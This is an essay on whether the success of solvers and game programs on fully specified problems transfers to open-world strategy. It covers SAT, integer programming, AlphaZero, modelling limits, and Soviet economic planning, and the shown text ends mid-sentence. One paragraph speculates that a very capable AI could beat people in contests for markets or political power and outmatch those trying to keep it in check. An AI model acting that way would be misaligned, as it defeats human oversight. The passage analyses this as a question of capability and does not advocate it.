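# Does the success of solvers on well-specified problems carry over to open-world strategic planning?

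## Solvers, models and the question of transfer

A solver is a computer program that takes a formally stated problem and returns a solution, or a proof that none exists. Engineers use solvers to check chip designs, airlines and railways use them to build schedules, and programs of a related kind play chess and Go far better than any person. For many of these problems, the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Solvers still handle very large practical cases, mostly because those cases have structure that the worst cases lack.

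Before a solver can start, someone has to write a model that describes the possible states, the available actions and their results, what the planner can observe, what counts as success, and how anyone else involved behaves. If the model is complete and correct, the problem is fully specified and only search remains, which is computation that looks for a good plan within the model. Strategy in business, politics or war seldom comes with such a model. Some of the rules are unknown, rivals hide facts, and people change their behavior once they see the plan. Whether solvers' success carries over to these settings, and how much of it does, is therefore a separate question from how good the solvers are.

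### How solvers work

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the plainest of these problems. Every variable is either true or false, and the solver must find values that make a whole formula true. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, give this example, in which ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not":

$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3)$$

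Suppose each variable represents whether one of three drivers works on Saturday. The four bracketed parts, called clauses, are then four rules: at least one driver works, not all three work, the first works only if the second does, and the second or the third works. Making $x_1$ and $x_2$ true and $x_3$ false satisfies all of them. Three variables allow only eight combinations, which anyone could check by hand, but $n$ variables allow $2^n$.

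A modern solver guesses a value for one variable and derives what follows, rather than going through the combinations in turn. If it guesses that the first driver works, the third clause forces the second driver to work too, and the second clause then keeps the third driver at home, which solves the formula with one guess. With a fifth rule, that the first driver works only if the third does, the same guess forces all three to work, which the second clause forbids. The solver traces this conflict back to the choices that caused it, in this case $x_1$ alone, and adds a new clause, $\lnot x_1$, so that it never tries that choice again. In a large formula the cause is usually a combination of values. Malik and Zhang (2009), in *Boolean Satisfiability*, show how the solver records such a combination as a clause and then jumps back past any guesses unrelated to the conflict. They estimate that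 with a million variables a solver might visit about a billion points in a day, out of a tree with $2^{1,000,000}$ leaves. When learned clauses and dead ends have ruled out the whole tree, the solver has proved that there is no solution.

Planning fits the same format if, as Malik and Zhang explain, one asks whether a robot can reach its goal within a fixed number of steps $k$, rather than whether it can ever reach it.

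Integer programming adds quantities and an objective. The model has whole-number variables, linear constraints on them, and a linear objective to minimise or maximise. A school timetable might have one variable for each combination of class, hour and room, equal to 1 if the class meets there at that hour and 0 otherwise. Constraints keep two classes out of the same room at once, and the objective might count the idle hours in teachers' days. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem much easier but can produce an answer with half a class on Monday and half on Tuesday. It then splits the problem into two versions, one that puts the class on Monday and one that forbids Monday, and solves each without the whole-number requirement. *Smart routes* (2026), a paper on vehicle-routing software, describes this method, known as branch and bound, along with cutting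 planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude fractional answers while keeping every whole-number one.

Relaxing a problem cannot make its best answer worse, so each relaxed answer is a limit on how good any real timetable in that branch could be. The solver can discard every branch whose limit is worse than a timetable it already has. Once no remaining branch could beat the current timetable, the solver has proved it optimal. Gleixner's *Computational Mixed-Integer Programming* treats the method as a generalisation of SAT and lists among its attractions that ready-made solvers separate modelling from algorithm design. A school that buys a solver still has to supply the model itself.

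Games need something more, because a fixed sequence of moves is of little use against an opponent. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combines search with self-play. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A tree search uses both to choose which continuations to simulate (800 per move during training) and produces better move probabilities than the network's own. The program plays both sides of each game, and training then moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search and its estimates towards the results of the games, so the next search starts from a better network. Starting from random play, the chess version trained on 44 million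 games in nine hours. It then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, while searching 80 thousand positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

DeepMind's team used the same algorithm for shogi and Go, but supplied it with "perfect knowledge of the game rules" for each game. The search used those rules to work out the position after every move, recognise the end of a game and score it.

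### The parts of a model

The three kinds of program differ a good deal, but one format is general enough to hold all their problems. Researchers call it a partially observable stochastic game. As *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) defines it, the model consists of

- a set of states $S$, and a probability distribution $b_0$ over the state in which things start;
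- a set of actions $A^i$ for each player $i$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows state $s$ when the players' combined action is $a$;
- a set of possible observations for each player, with the probability of each;
- a reward $r^i(s,a)$ for each player, which expresses that player's goal;
- a number of time steps, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count.

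Other agents are added to this list as players with their own actions, observations and rewards. Simpler models are special cases. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the multi-agent models that planning researchers and game theorists call by different names differ only in what the agents can see and whether they want the same thing. With a single agent who sees everything and whose actions have deterministic effects, the model reduces to the classical planning problem. Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, sets out its components for students: states, actions, a function giving the next state, costs, a start state and a set of goal states. A solution is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to a goal.

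Chess specifies every part of the problem. The state includes the pieces on the board, castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, and AlphaZero receives all of these as input. Its list of conceivable moves has 4,672 entries, and the program masks out the illegal ones. Each move leads to exactly one new position, both players see everything, and the goal is to win. The rules don't determine which move the opponent will play, but they define every move the opponent could play. Because the players' goals are exactly opposed, this is enough to search for moves that hold up against the best reply.

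Timetabling is simpler still. The states are partly filled timetables, an action puts a class into a slot, the effect is certain, and the school's records hold all the relevant facts. The model leaves out other agents, which is fine provided nobody reacts to the timetable in a way that matters.

### A delivery firm with two decisions

Suppose a delivery firm must route its vans every morning. This year it must also decide which new city to enter, while an established rival watches its job advertisements and warehouse leases and reacts to them.

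The first task is an integer program. *An Exact Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for the Vehicle Routing Problem with Floating Targets* (2026) uses a formulation that serves here too. Let $\theta_r$ be 1 if some van drives route $r$ and 0 otherwise, let $c_r$ be the cost of that route, and let $a_{jr}$ be 1 if the route includes stop $j$. With $K$ vans, the firm's problem is

$$\min \sum_r c_r\theta_r \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r a_{jr}\theta_r \ge 1 \ \text{for every stop } j, \qquad \sum_r \theta_r \le K, \qquad \theta_r \in \{0,1\}.$$

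The task is to find the cheapest set of routes that reaches every stop with the vans available. It can be described in two lines, but it is hard to compute. The number of possible routes grows factorially with the number of stops, so nobody can list them all.

The second task has the same parts on paper.

| Part of the model | Routing the vans | Choosing a city |
|---|---|---|
| States | Given: parcels, addresses, vans | Partly missing: demand, contracts and the rival's finances all matter, and the list may be incomplete |
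| Actions | Given: every route through the day's stops | Partly given: the firm can list cities, but it could also buy a local courier, enter quietly or wait |
| Transitions | Given: travel times and costs | Missing: nobody has a table of how customers respond to a new service |
| Observations | Given: every address is visible once the vans are full | Partly missing: the rival's posted prices are visible, its private contracts and plans are not |
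| Goal | Given: lowest total cost | Unsettled: profit over two years or ten, and at what risk |
| Other agents | None | Missing: what the rival wants, what it notices and what it is able to do |

The second task can still be treated formally, because a partially observable stochastic game can represent both the rival and the hidden facts. The difficulty is in filling in the model. Some entries are numbers that the firm doesn't know but could estimate, such as the demand for next-day delivery. Others are possibilities that the firm has not thought to list. If the rival persuades the city council to ban vans from the centre, and the model doesn't include that event, no amount of search inside the model will prepare the firm for it. An open world is a setting like this, where events and actions outside the model can occur. Strategic planning means choosing actions over a long period when the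 result also depends on other agents' choices, and the choice of a city is a small case of it.

An incomplete model can still be acceptable. Nau tells students that "Most real-world environments don't satisfy the assumptions" of classical planning, but that the resulting errors are tolerable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. A van arriving ten minutes late is tolerable by this standard, but a ten-year lease on a warehouse in the wrong city is not, because the consequences are severe.

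### Three questions that people run together

"Can a computer plan this?" may be a question about computation, about the model or about the goal. Some invented figures for the city decision pull them apart. Say the larger city would earn the firm 10 million a year if the rival keeps its prices and lose it 6 million a year if the rival cuts them, while the smaller city would earn 3 million either way. If $p$ is the probability of a price cut, the larger city has the higher expected profit when

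$$10(1-p) - 6p > 3,$$

that is, when $p$ is below about 44 per cent.

The computation takes one line, so a faster computer would not help. The model may still be wrong, because it depends on $p$ and on the assumption that the rival's only possible response is to cut prices. The value of $p$ may also change with how the firm enters and how the rival interprets the entry. Even if the model is perfect, maximising expected profit may be the wrong goal. Suppose $p$ is 20 per cent, well under the threshold, but a loss of 6 million would bankrupt the firm. The owners should then probably take the smaller city.

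The goal is formally part of the model, but it deserves its own question because checking it means comparing it with what people actually want, whereas a travel time is checked against the road.

Even van routing is more complicated in practice than in the two-line formula. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the parcel company UPS built ORION, the system that orders the stops of its 55,000 American drivers, and all three questions arose in that work. The first problem was computing time. Integer programming took too long, since drivers leave as soon as their vans are full, and UPS estimated that one unproductive minute per driver per day costs it 15 million dollars a year. So the team wrote a faster approximate method. It found cheaper routes in the laboratory, but months of road tests showed that drivers could not use them. The faults were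 in the model, so more search would not have removed them. The routes changed pattern from day to day and ignored how the van was loaded, so drivers lost time hunting for parcels. The routes also put deliveries to businesses at the end of the day, when the driver was due to collect from those same businesses, and the maps had customers in the wrong places.

UPS had been delivering parcels for about a century but had few written rules for what made a route good, so the team had to work out the rules by building routes by hand and studying them. It then limited how far a customer's place in the order of stops could shift, corrected the maps, and added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. The team also had to address the goal itself, because some of the company's long-standing performance measures conflicted with the project's aims. During a demonstration ride, a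 vice president wondered aloud whether UPS had spent years rewarding its drivers for doing the wrong thing.

So it can take people a long time, and some expense, to make a problem "fully specified". At the time of the article, preparing a single route for ORION still took a team member six days on average. But UPS could drive a proposed route, see it fail and try again the next day on much the same streets. A firm choosing a city gets few attempts, and its rival learns from each one.

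### The question of transfer

Solvers already transfer from one fully specified problem to another. SAT solvers schedule basketball games and check circuits, and AlphaZero's algorithm mastered three different games. In each case, people supplied a new model and the search method carried over. The trained skill carried over much less. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that an AlphaZero network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The harder question is whether excellent search still produces excellent results when nobody can supply a complete and correct model, and when other people respond to the plan.

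Operations researchers, who build such models for firms and armies, have worried about this for decades. Ackoff and Sasieni, in *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, warn that an optimal solution improves a real system only as far as the model describes that system accurately. Ackoff later argued that managers face shifting tangles of interacting problems, which he called "messes", rather than separate problems. *Problems of Quantitative Models in Large Management Information Systems* uses the same term and acknowledges that the profession keeps putting optimising models into such systems, knowing that events outside the models will disturb their effects.

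The answer matters more in debates about very capable AI. If success at search carries over, a system could also beat people in contests for markets or political power, and those hoping to keep it in check would be as outmatched as a chess amateur against Stockfish. If the real limit is its model of the world, the system's advantage would depend much more on data, experiments and time, which other people can observe and sometimes withhold. A machine might also become better than people at writing the model, a possibility that the contrast between search and model tends to hide.

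## What successful solvers depend on

In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that SAT is NP-complete. A method that solved every formula quickly, in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length, would therefore solve thousands of other hard problems quickly too. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Szeider (2022) calculates in his lecture slides that one proven worst-case bound, $1.364^n$ steps for a formula with $n$ variables, comes to about twice the age of the universe for 200 variables at one step per nanosecond.

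Solvers nevertheless routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, or tens of millions according to Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*. But a formula's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Vardi points out in *The Automated-Reasoning Revolution* that no solver then in existence could solve some formulas with a few hundred variables.

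The theorem is compatible with solvers' success in practice because it concerns the worst case. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* (Roughgarden, 2018) describes worst-case analysis as a modelling choice that summarizes an algorithm by its worst performance on any input of a given size. One family of hard formulas is enough to make SAT hard in this sense, even if nobody needs to solve them.

SAT is not easy on average. When a solver reports that a formula has no solution, the clauses it has learned amount to a proof in a system called resolution, so it cannot finish in fewer steps than the shortest such proof. Resolution has one rule, which derives "$w$ or $u$" from "$v$ or $w$" and "not $v$ or $u$". Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) explain in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that if the clauses are drawn at random, in a certain ratio to the number of variables, and the formula has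 no solution, the shortest proof is almost certain to be exponentially long. Solvers' success on industrial formulas must therefore depend on something particular to those formulas.

### Two decades of speed-ups

Progress is easier to measure in integer programming, the method behind the timetable and the van routes. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from around 2001 with solvers from 2020 on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver from each era for each problem. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they also ran an old solver on both a Pentium III and the modern computer. Linear programs in the table are problems without the whole-number requirement.

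| Average speed-up, about 2001 to 2020 | Linear programs | Integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| From better algorithms | about 9 times | about 50 times |
| From faster computers | about 20 times | about 20 times |
| Together | about 180 times | about 1,000 times |

The algorithmic averages cover only problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. The larger change is in the problems that the old solvers could not solve in that time. Of the 240 problems in a standard benchmark collection, 149 were beyond every old solver, even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers solved these in 104 seconds on average (a geometric mean). Faster hardware would not have achieved this, because few problems were just out of the old solvers' reach. Only 14 took those solvers between 2 and 24 hours. Most of the new techniques exploit special structure in the problems or fix a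 weakness on one class of them, and nearly all are meant to reduce the number of branches the solver has to visit. On one problem, bell5, that number fell from 687,056 to 915.

Other papers report much larger speed-ups. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speed-up since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude and adds that work on graphics processors is producing further gains. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a factor of 780,000 from software alone between 1991 and 2015, and 450 billion with hardware included. Such numbers depend heavily on how one counts the problems that the old solver never finished. Koch's team could get factors from 37 to 8,125 on the same benchmark by varying the time limit and the penalty for unsolved problems. Their factor of 50 is safer, although it may still overstate the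 improvement because developers tune the new solvers on these benchmarks.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared 20-year-old SAT solvers on new computers with new solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had improved SAT solving at least as much as better hardware had.

A selection effect in benchmarks also matters for transfer. Koch and colleagues note that modelers rely on what current solvers can do, so benchmark collections under-represent kinds of model that solvers can't yet handle. Problems that nobody knows how to write down must be even more under-represented, since they never reach a benchmark.

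### What kind of structure?

The usual explanation is that industrial formulas contain a hidden structure, which solvers exploit without being explicitly programmed to look for it. Researchers have had difficulty identifying that structure. Ganesh and Vardi (2020) called their book chapter on the subject *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers*, and both were still working on the puzzle in 2026. Researchers have looked for a measure that guarantees that a formula with a good score is easy and also tracks how long real solvers take on real formulas. According to Li and colleagues, nobody had shown by 2021 that any one measure did both across a large share of industrial formulas.

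A formula with low treewidth is guaranteed to be easy for some algorithms, however many variables it has, because their running time is exponential only in the treewidth. Treewidth is defined on a graph with a dot for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause. It measures how far this graph is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1. A graph of $n$ variables that are all joined to each other has treewidth $n-1$. But the solvers used in industry work differently. *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks* (Mateescu, 2011) reports upper and lower bounds on the treewidth of 287 industrial formulas from a solver competition. The winning solver failed on some formulas that had lower treewidth than others it solved.

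Backdoors are sets of variables that make the rest of the formula easy once the solver has set them. They also come with a guarantee, but Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) report in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* that industrial formulas often have only large backdoors, and that backdoor size correlates weakly with solving time.

In most industrial formulas, the variables form communities, which are clusters with many shared clauses inside them and few between them. Random formulas lack this structure, and formulas with more of it tend to be solved faster. But Mull and colleagues prove that community structure doesn't guarantee fast solving. They take any hard formula and add a new variable $x$, along with the clause $x \lor y \lor z$ for every pair of old variables $y$ and $z$. Setting $x$ to true satisfies all the new clauses, so the problem is exactly as hard as before, but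 now every variable shares a clause with every other. They then make many copies of this formula, each with its own variable names. Each copy is a perfect community with no links to the others, yet any solver that handles the collection has also solved the original formula.

Li's team used communities nested within communities to predict solving time. On 10,869 formulas, their statistical model reached an $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The model predicts well, but this correlation doesn't show that the nested structure causes the differences in solving time.

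The most informative experiment so far is in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). It used 766 industrial benchmark problems, each of which was to determine whether a system can reach a forbidden state within a given number of steps. The researchers raised the number of steps from 1 to 100 and measured how solving time grew with the size of the formula. Growth was linear for 333 problems, polynomial for 268, exponential for 148 and unclear for 17. So about a fifth of the problems showed the exponential growth that the theory gives reason to fear, although the benchmark suite and the software were the same for all of them. Treewidth and community structure did not distinguish the problems where solving time grew slowly from those where it grew quickly.

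What did separate them was a measure that Singh's team had proposed, called a proofdoor. The idea is to cut a formula that has no solution into chunks and work through them in order, carrying forward only a summary of what the earlier chunks imply for the later ones. Say there are $n$ variables and $k$ chunks, and no summary has more than $c$ clauses. Let $w$ measure how tangled each chunk is, and let $s$ be the number of clauses from one summary that the solver needs to derive a clause of the next. Then the formula has a resolution proof of size

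$$O(n \, 3^{w+s} \, k \, c).$$

Only $w$ and $s$ appear in the exponent. If they grow no faster than the logarithm of $n$, and $k$ and $c$ grow no faster than $n$, the whole proof grows only polynomially in $n$.

On the fast families in the experiment, the solver usually built up small summaries of this kind, chunk by chunk. On the slow families, the summaries that the researchers could compute grew exponentially. The researchers then shuffled the clauses in the fast formulas and the terms within each clause. Solving time rose by 738 per cent on average, even though shuffling leaves the logical problem unchanged. Industrial formulas are apparently easy partly because of the order in which engineers' software writes them.

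These results don't fully explain why solvers succeed. The theorem about solvers assumes an idealised one that always picks the right variable to guess next, and many calculations for slow families timed out. Singh and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a family of formulas has short proofs, which limits how complete any explanation can be.

### Problems without an enemy

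Malik and Zhang give a broader reason for the success, the "non-adversarial nature of practical instances". A worst-case bound has to hold even for a formula chosen by a malicious expert who has studied the solver. The people who produce industrial formulas aren't trying to make them hard to solve. A chip designer wants a working chip, and builds it from modules that colleagues can understand and test. The formula is a by-product of that design and probably inherits its modular structure.

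Cryptographers try to design ciphers that nobody can break, and Fichte and colleagues list cryptographic formulas among those on which solvers do badly. Solver competitions also include hand-crafted formulas. According to *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017), many of these are much smaller than industrial formulas but often very hard.

Malik and Zhang's phrase is only a partial explanation, because random formulas are difficult even though nobody designs them to be. The lack of an enemy helps because the people who write practical problems tend to put structure into them for their own reasons.

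### Five conditions

These results and the game programs suggest that the success of solvers depends on five conditions. The conditions are generalised from cases, and the example of the firm choosing a city is a useful test of each.

1. Someone supplies a correct model. The logic gates of a circuit correspond directly to "and", "or" and "not", so translating a chip design into a formula is straightforward and loses nothing. The firm doesn't meet this condition, since much of its model is missing.

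2. The problem has structure that the solver can exploit. When engineers check a circuit over many time steps, each step connects directly only to the next, so the solver can often finish with one and carry a summary forward. The firm may well meet this condition, since demand in one city hardly depends on demand in another, although a rival with one budget for all its cities ties them together.

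3. Nobody designs the problem to defeat the solver. A school timetable is awkward because some teachers work part-time and there is only one laboratory, and no one gains if the solver fails. In chess the opponent does want the program to lose, but can't hide a piece or change the rules. The firm's rival can hide its costs, and might lease a warehouse it doesn't need just to mislead, so the firm doesn't meet this condition.

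4. Checking a proposed solution is cheap. To check an answer to a SAT problem, a program reads through the clauses once. Solvers can also write out their proofs that no solution exists for independent programs to check, and one such proof, for a problem in mathematics, runs to some 200 terabytes. Chess meets only a weaker version: nobody can cheaply confirm that a move is the best one, but the rules score a finished game at once. The firm doesn't meet even that version, because profits take years to show and it never learns what the other city would have earned.

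5. Failures cost little and the solver can try again. Some SAT solvers abandon their search and start afresh about every 50 dead ends, keeping the clauses they have learned, and AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself millions of times. The firm gets few attempts, each of them expensive.

Solvers still fail on a hard random formula of a few hundred variables, which meets every condition except the second, so at least that condition is necessary. Some of the others can partly compensate for one another. UPS had a badly wrong model, but its failures did little harm, which made up for it. The firm choosing a city also lacks a good model, and its failures would do much more harm.

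### What follows for strategy

Planning against opponents with hidden information is harder in the worst case than SAT, but as the record of solvers shows, this doesn't mean that machines can't do it. A hardness theorem covers every possible problem of a given form, and the ones that people actually face may all be among the easy ones. Vardi makes a similar point about the theory itself. A method that solved all NP-complete problems in $n^{1000}$ steps would count as efficient in theory but be useless in practice. The theory would not count $n^{\log\log\log n}$ steps as efficient, even though the exponent is only about 2 for a million variables (with logarithms to base 2). The firm's decision may also be a small problem, since its calculation takes only one line.

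The opposite inference, that solvers will succeed at strategy because they have succeeded elsewhere, is no safer. Solvers have succeeded on problems that people had already managed to write down, most of which had helpful structure and no opponent. The firm clearly meets at most one of the five conditions.

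## The argument that the model, not the search, is the bottleneck

A correct model may be the most important thing the delivery firm lacks. The argument that not having one would hold back even a machine with superhuman search has four premises.

1. Solvers succeed when someone supplies an adequate model.
2. For strategy in the open world, nobody supplies one.
3. When a model is wrong enough, searching it harder adds little or does harm.
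4. Building a better model depends on data, experiments and other people's reactions, so greater computing power speeds it up much less than it speeds up search.

If all four are true, superior search gives only a modest advantage in strategy.

UPS's early routes, which drivers could not use, fit premise 3. But the words "wrong enough" matter, because Ackoff and Sasieni expect the best plan in a good model to be close to the best plan in reality.

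The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Company directors also have to build their own models from experience, and a machine could try to do the same. If it could build models as fast as it searches them, the conclusion would be false even if the other three premises were true.

The argument also has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, modelling is the scarcer input today, so a firm that wants better plans should spend money learning about its customers and rivals before it buys a faster solver. In the strong version, modelling will remain the scarcer input for any AI, however capable. The weak version could be true for years and then stop being true, so only the strong version implies a lasting limit on what a machine could achieve as a strategist.

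### Small worlds, wicked problems and messes

The American statistician Leonard Savage worried about the limits of formal planning in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the book that set out modern Bayesian decision theory. Savage's planner lists the possible states of the world and treats each act $f$ as a rule that assigns a consequence $f(s)$ to every state $s$. If the planner's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the planner chooses as if maximising

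$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)),$$

where $P(s)$ is the planner's probability for the state and $u$ measures how good the consequence is. The firm's calculation about the two cities had this form, with two states: the rival cuts its prices or keeps them.

Savage thought his decision theory made sense only in a "small world", roughly one where the planner can consider every act in every state before choosing. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else, and complains that modern Bayesians do so all the time. Savage's own examples of tasks too big for the method were planning a picnic and playing chess. Programs have since become superhuman at chess without considering every line of play, but a picnic can still fail because of something the planner never listed, such as a wasps' nest. Savage's warning therefore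 covers two obstacles, since a planner may have listed too many possibilities to compute or may have left some out.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, asked whether the second kind of obstacle puts a problem out of a machine's reach. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) defines a problem as well structured to the extent that it meets six criteria. First, a machine could apply a definite test to any proposed solution. Second, some representation can hold the start, the goal and every state in between. Third, it can hold every move the solver might consider. Fourth, it can hold any knowledge the solver might acquire. Fifth, if the solver acts on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects with complete accuracy. Sixth, all this takes only a practicable amount of computation.

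Designing a house meets almost none of the criteria for a well-structured problem. No architect can list all the possible materials in advance (Simon's list includes Vermont marble, camel hides and ice), and nobody predicted what New York's air would do to the color of the Seagram Building. Simon argued that architects still manage to design houses because they work on one small, well-structured problem at a time, such as the heating system. Each problem reminds them of further requirements, which change the next problem. A robot could manage in the same way, by revising its internal model whenever something unexpected happened. Simon concluded that there is no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that AI would not need fundamentally new methods to handle both.

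Programs have mastered chess, though Simon counted a whole game as ill structured because the programs of 1973 kept running into consequences they had not predicted. This seems to support him, but the rules of chess were always known, and the game fell short of his criteria for a well-structured problem only because computers were too slow. A model is also easier to revise when the missing facts are available. An architect remembers many other houses and a robot can look at the room again, but the firm has never competed with this rival and can't see its plans.

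In the same year, two Berkeley professors, Rittel and Webber (1973), reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They call the problems of public policy "wicked", meaning tricky or malignant rather than evil, and those of science and engineering "tame". Finding checkmate in five moves is one of their tame problems. Several of the ten properties they ascribe to wicked problems describe the firm's position well. Nobody can list all the possible plans, no test settles whether a plan was right, and every attempt leaves traces the planner can't undo. For example, a city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it.

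Rittel and Webber's main claim is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. If people are poor because they lack skills, the problem lies partly in the schools, and if they are poor because they are ill, it lies partly in the health services. The choice of description therefore partly determines the remedy. Rittel and Webber apply this to optimization models. They write that deciding which solutions to allow and how to measure performance "is the wicked part of the problem", and they think it very likely matters more than the later search for an optimum. More data would not always help with these decisions, because people who want different things will judge the same result differently.

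Some of this is overstated. Cities do run pilot schemes, and the planners of a new freeway can study hundreds of old ones. Some human planners also handle wicked problems better than others, so the wickedness of a problem doesn't rule out a machine doing better than people.

Russell Ackoff was a leading figure in operations research and a critic of it. *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (Ackoff, 1979) criticizes the field's idea of optimization and its pursuit of objectivity, and calls for a complete rethinking of its methods and teaching. Ackoff wrote that problems are "extracted from messes by analysis" (quoted on the site WIST), and he thought that the extraction caused the harm. In a 1972 address, quoted in an obituary by INFORMS (2009), the American society for the field, he described how "messes were murdered by reducing them to problems", and problems in turn by reducing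 them to models. For the firm, the choice of city affects how much it can borrow and whom it can hire, so a perfectly accurate model of the city decision on its own could still lead to a bad plan for the company.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a specialist in automated planning, came closest to the argument in its present form. In *Model-Lite Planning for the Web Age Masses* (2007), he observed that planning researchers had concentrated, with much success, on producing plans efficiently from complete models. But in many domains, he argued, the "first bottleneck" is getting any model at all, and writing one takes so much work that the planner is unusable. He proposed planners that can work from less complete models, even if they can then do less.

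These writers disagree about how serious the difficulty is. Kambhampati asserts only the weak version and treats the shortage of models as something engineers can reduce. Simon's conclusion is incompatible with the strong version. Rittel and Webber give the strong version the most support, since they believe that one part of the model, the goal, is not a fact anyone could discover. But their point is about defining success for a divided public, so a firm or an army that knows what it wants avoids much of the problem.

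### Is choosing a model just another search?

The main objection to premise 4 is that choosing a model is itself a search. The modeler looks through hypotheses about customers and rivals, or through computer programs that could have produced the observed data, and keeps those that do well. A machine that searches better should then also model better, which makes the distinction between model and search less clear. Simon mentions an early program of this sort, which he built with J. R. Hayes. It turned simple problem instructions in ordinary English into a formal statement that a solver could use.

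Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell also argued that real work remains after somebody has given a problem its structure. Otherwise, they pointed out, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be hard, because the later ones could reuse the structure. This is fair for chess, where people wrote the rules down once and each new game is still difficult. Strategic problems repeat less, because the rival learns from each attempt and a model that worked in one city may fail in the next.

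The best reply accepts that modelling is a search and looks at how that search keeps score. A chess program can score a line of play from the rules, as often as it likes and at almost no cost. A search over models has to score each one against evidence from the world, which may be scarce. Bayes' rule makes the point exact. For two models $m_1$ and $m_2$ and a body of data $D$,

$$\frac{P(m_1 \mid D)}{P(m_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid m_1)}{P(D \mid m_2)} \times \frac{P(m_1)}{P(m_2)}.$$

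The left side is the odds between the models after seeing the data, and the last fraction is the odds before. The data affect the result only through the middle fraction.

Suppose the firm's rival has faced two newcomers, both in its home city, and cut its prices both times. One model is that the rival cuts prices whenever a newcomer enters, and another is that it does so only in its home city. Both models predict the two cases perfectly, so the middle fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. But for a city far from the rival's home, the probability of a price cut is near 100 per cent under the first model and near zero under the second, and the firm's choice depended on whether that probability was above or below about 44 per cent. A faster computer could generate more models, but it could not use those two cases to tell the first two apart.

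This reply has limits too. Evidence is sometimes scarce only because nobody has had time to go through it. The firm may have access to much more than it has used, such as the rival's accounts, old interviews with its managers and the history of similar price wars, and a machine could read all of it. A machine might also find the cheapest experiment to distinguish between the models, perhaps a small trial service in a third city.

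So premise 4 is really a claim about amounts. Let $w$ be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for the world, for instance for customers to try a service or for a rival to respond. If everything else becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s},$$

which can never exceed $1/w$. A firm that spends half its time waiting can at most double its pace, even if its computers become a million times faster. If waiting takes up only a hundredth of the time, the firm could work up to a hundred times faster. Anyone who defends the strong version has to believe that $w$ is large for the kinds of strategy that matter, and that no AI will find a way to shrink it. The formula also measures only speed. A better modeler might draw more from the same wait, by running a more informative trial.

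### A test case: planning a national economy

Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether a government could plan a whole economy. In the late 1930s, the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed what is now called linear programming to solve practical problems in industry. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) examines whether the method could have been used to plan the entire Soviet economy, as characters in Francis Spufford's book *Red Plenty* dream of doing.

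In a reply to critics two weeks later, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, the statistician writes the problem as

$$\max_y \; v \cdot y \quad \text{subject to} \quad Cy \le x.$$

Here $y$ is how much of each good to make, $v$ is how much one unit of each good is worth, $x$ is how much of each resource is available, and $C$ is how much of each resource one unit of each good uses. Someone has to supply $v$, $x$, and $C$ before the solver can find $y$.

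An invented economy has 180 metres of cloth and 100 hours of labor. A towel needs one metre and one hour, a sheet needs three metres and one hour, and the planners value a sheet at twice a towel. The best plan is 60 towels and 40 sheets, worth 140 towels. One more metre of cloth would raise that total by half a towel, and so would one more hour of labor. These gains are the "shadow prices" of cloth and labor. Some Soviet reformers hoped that planners could announce such prices and leave production decisions to the factories.

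#### The computing

To estimate the size of a plan for a real economy, Shalizi starts from an estimate that the Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products in 1983. A good solver in 2012 could handle that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, and he generously rounds this down to one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to a customer in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate variable for each product in each place. With a thousand places, a number he calls very conservative, the plan has 12 billion variables.

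The best guarantee he cites for solving a problem with $n$ variables and $m$ constraints, to within an error of $\epsilon$, is a number of steps proportional to

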